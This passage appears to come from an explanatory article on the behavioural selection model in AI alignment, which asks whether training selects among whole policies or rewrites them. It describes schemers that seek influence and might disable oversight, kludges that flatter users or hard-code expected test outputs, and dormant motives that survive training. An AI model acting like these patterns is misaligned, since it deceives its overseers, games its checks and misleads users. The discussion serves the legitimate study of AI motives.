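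The experiments show that selection among whole policies can happen in a network, but the first stage of training had installed those policies and tied each one to a recognisable opening. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is small and artificial. The results do not show that an ordinary language model contains such separate policies.

### From selection to motives

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, use selection to reason about what goals a trained system will have. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris call their version the behavioural selection model, and Barzdukas and colleagues regard their experiments as a special case of it. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the candidates for selection are "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's processing that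 drive its actions. The model predicts that the patterns with influence after training will tend to be those that drove actions during training that caused them to be selected.

The post describes three kinds of pattern that could do well:

- Fitness-seekers want influence after training for its own sake, or something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal and seek influence as a means to it.
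- Kludges follow a collection of habits that earned reward in training, such as flattering users or writing code that only passes the known tests.

At their best, all three behave the same way during training, so their behavior there does not distinguish them. They could behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable oversight when it gets the chance, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

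If the patterns behave identically in training, they earn the same reward, so reward alone cannot explain why one becomes dominant. As with any equally rewarded types, the outcome then depends on how common each was at the start. The selection argument therefore cannot predict motives without further evidence about which patterns the base model already contains, or how easily training can build each one.

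The post says the model also leaves out how an AI system's own reflection shapes its motives, which could be their main cause. It also omits changes in motives after training, which may happen as systems exchange information and keep memories. The post compares these changes to the influence of culture on people, whose motives do not all come from selection in ancestral environments.

One objection to the whole approach is that a gradient update changes the parameters that produced the behaviour, rather than choosing among finished candidates. A motive could therefore form, merge with another or change its content during training. The equations for shared parameters support this objection. Treating the candidates as fixed is an assumption, because a single network has no population of complete motives for training to select from.

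Suppose a model can pass software tests either by repairing the program or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Both methods earn reward, and both use parameters for reading the tests. Training can strengthen these shared parameters without either method replacing the other. The model might end up reading the tests closely and using whichever method is easier, a pattern that did not exist at the start.

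Selection is still relevant despite this objection, because gradient updates favour changes that raise reward. The previous section showed that these updates match selection among slightly different networks. This supports predictions about which behaviour training will reinforce. Predictions about competition between complete motives also require the motives to stay largely intact while their influence changes.

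Patterns that are inactive during training may be especially hard to predict. Training barely corrects behaviour that never appears, although updates to shared parameters can still change it. A dormant motive could therefore survive, weaken or grow without affecting any reward.

Researchers could use Barzdukas and colleagues' models to test whether training selects policies or rewrites them. After training a model on label A, they could ask it a question labelled B and start its answer with Bob's name. If the model still answered as accurately as Bob did before that training, the training would mainly have made Bob less common. If it refused or made more mistakes, the training would have changed Bob as well.
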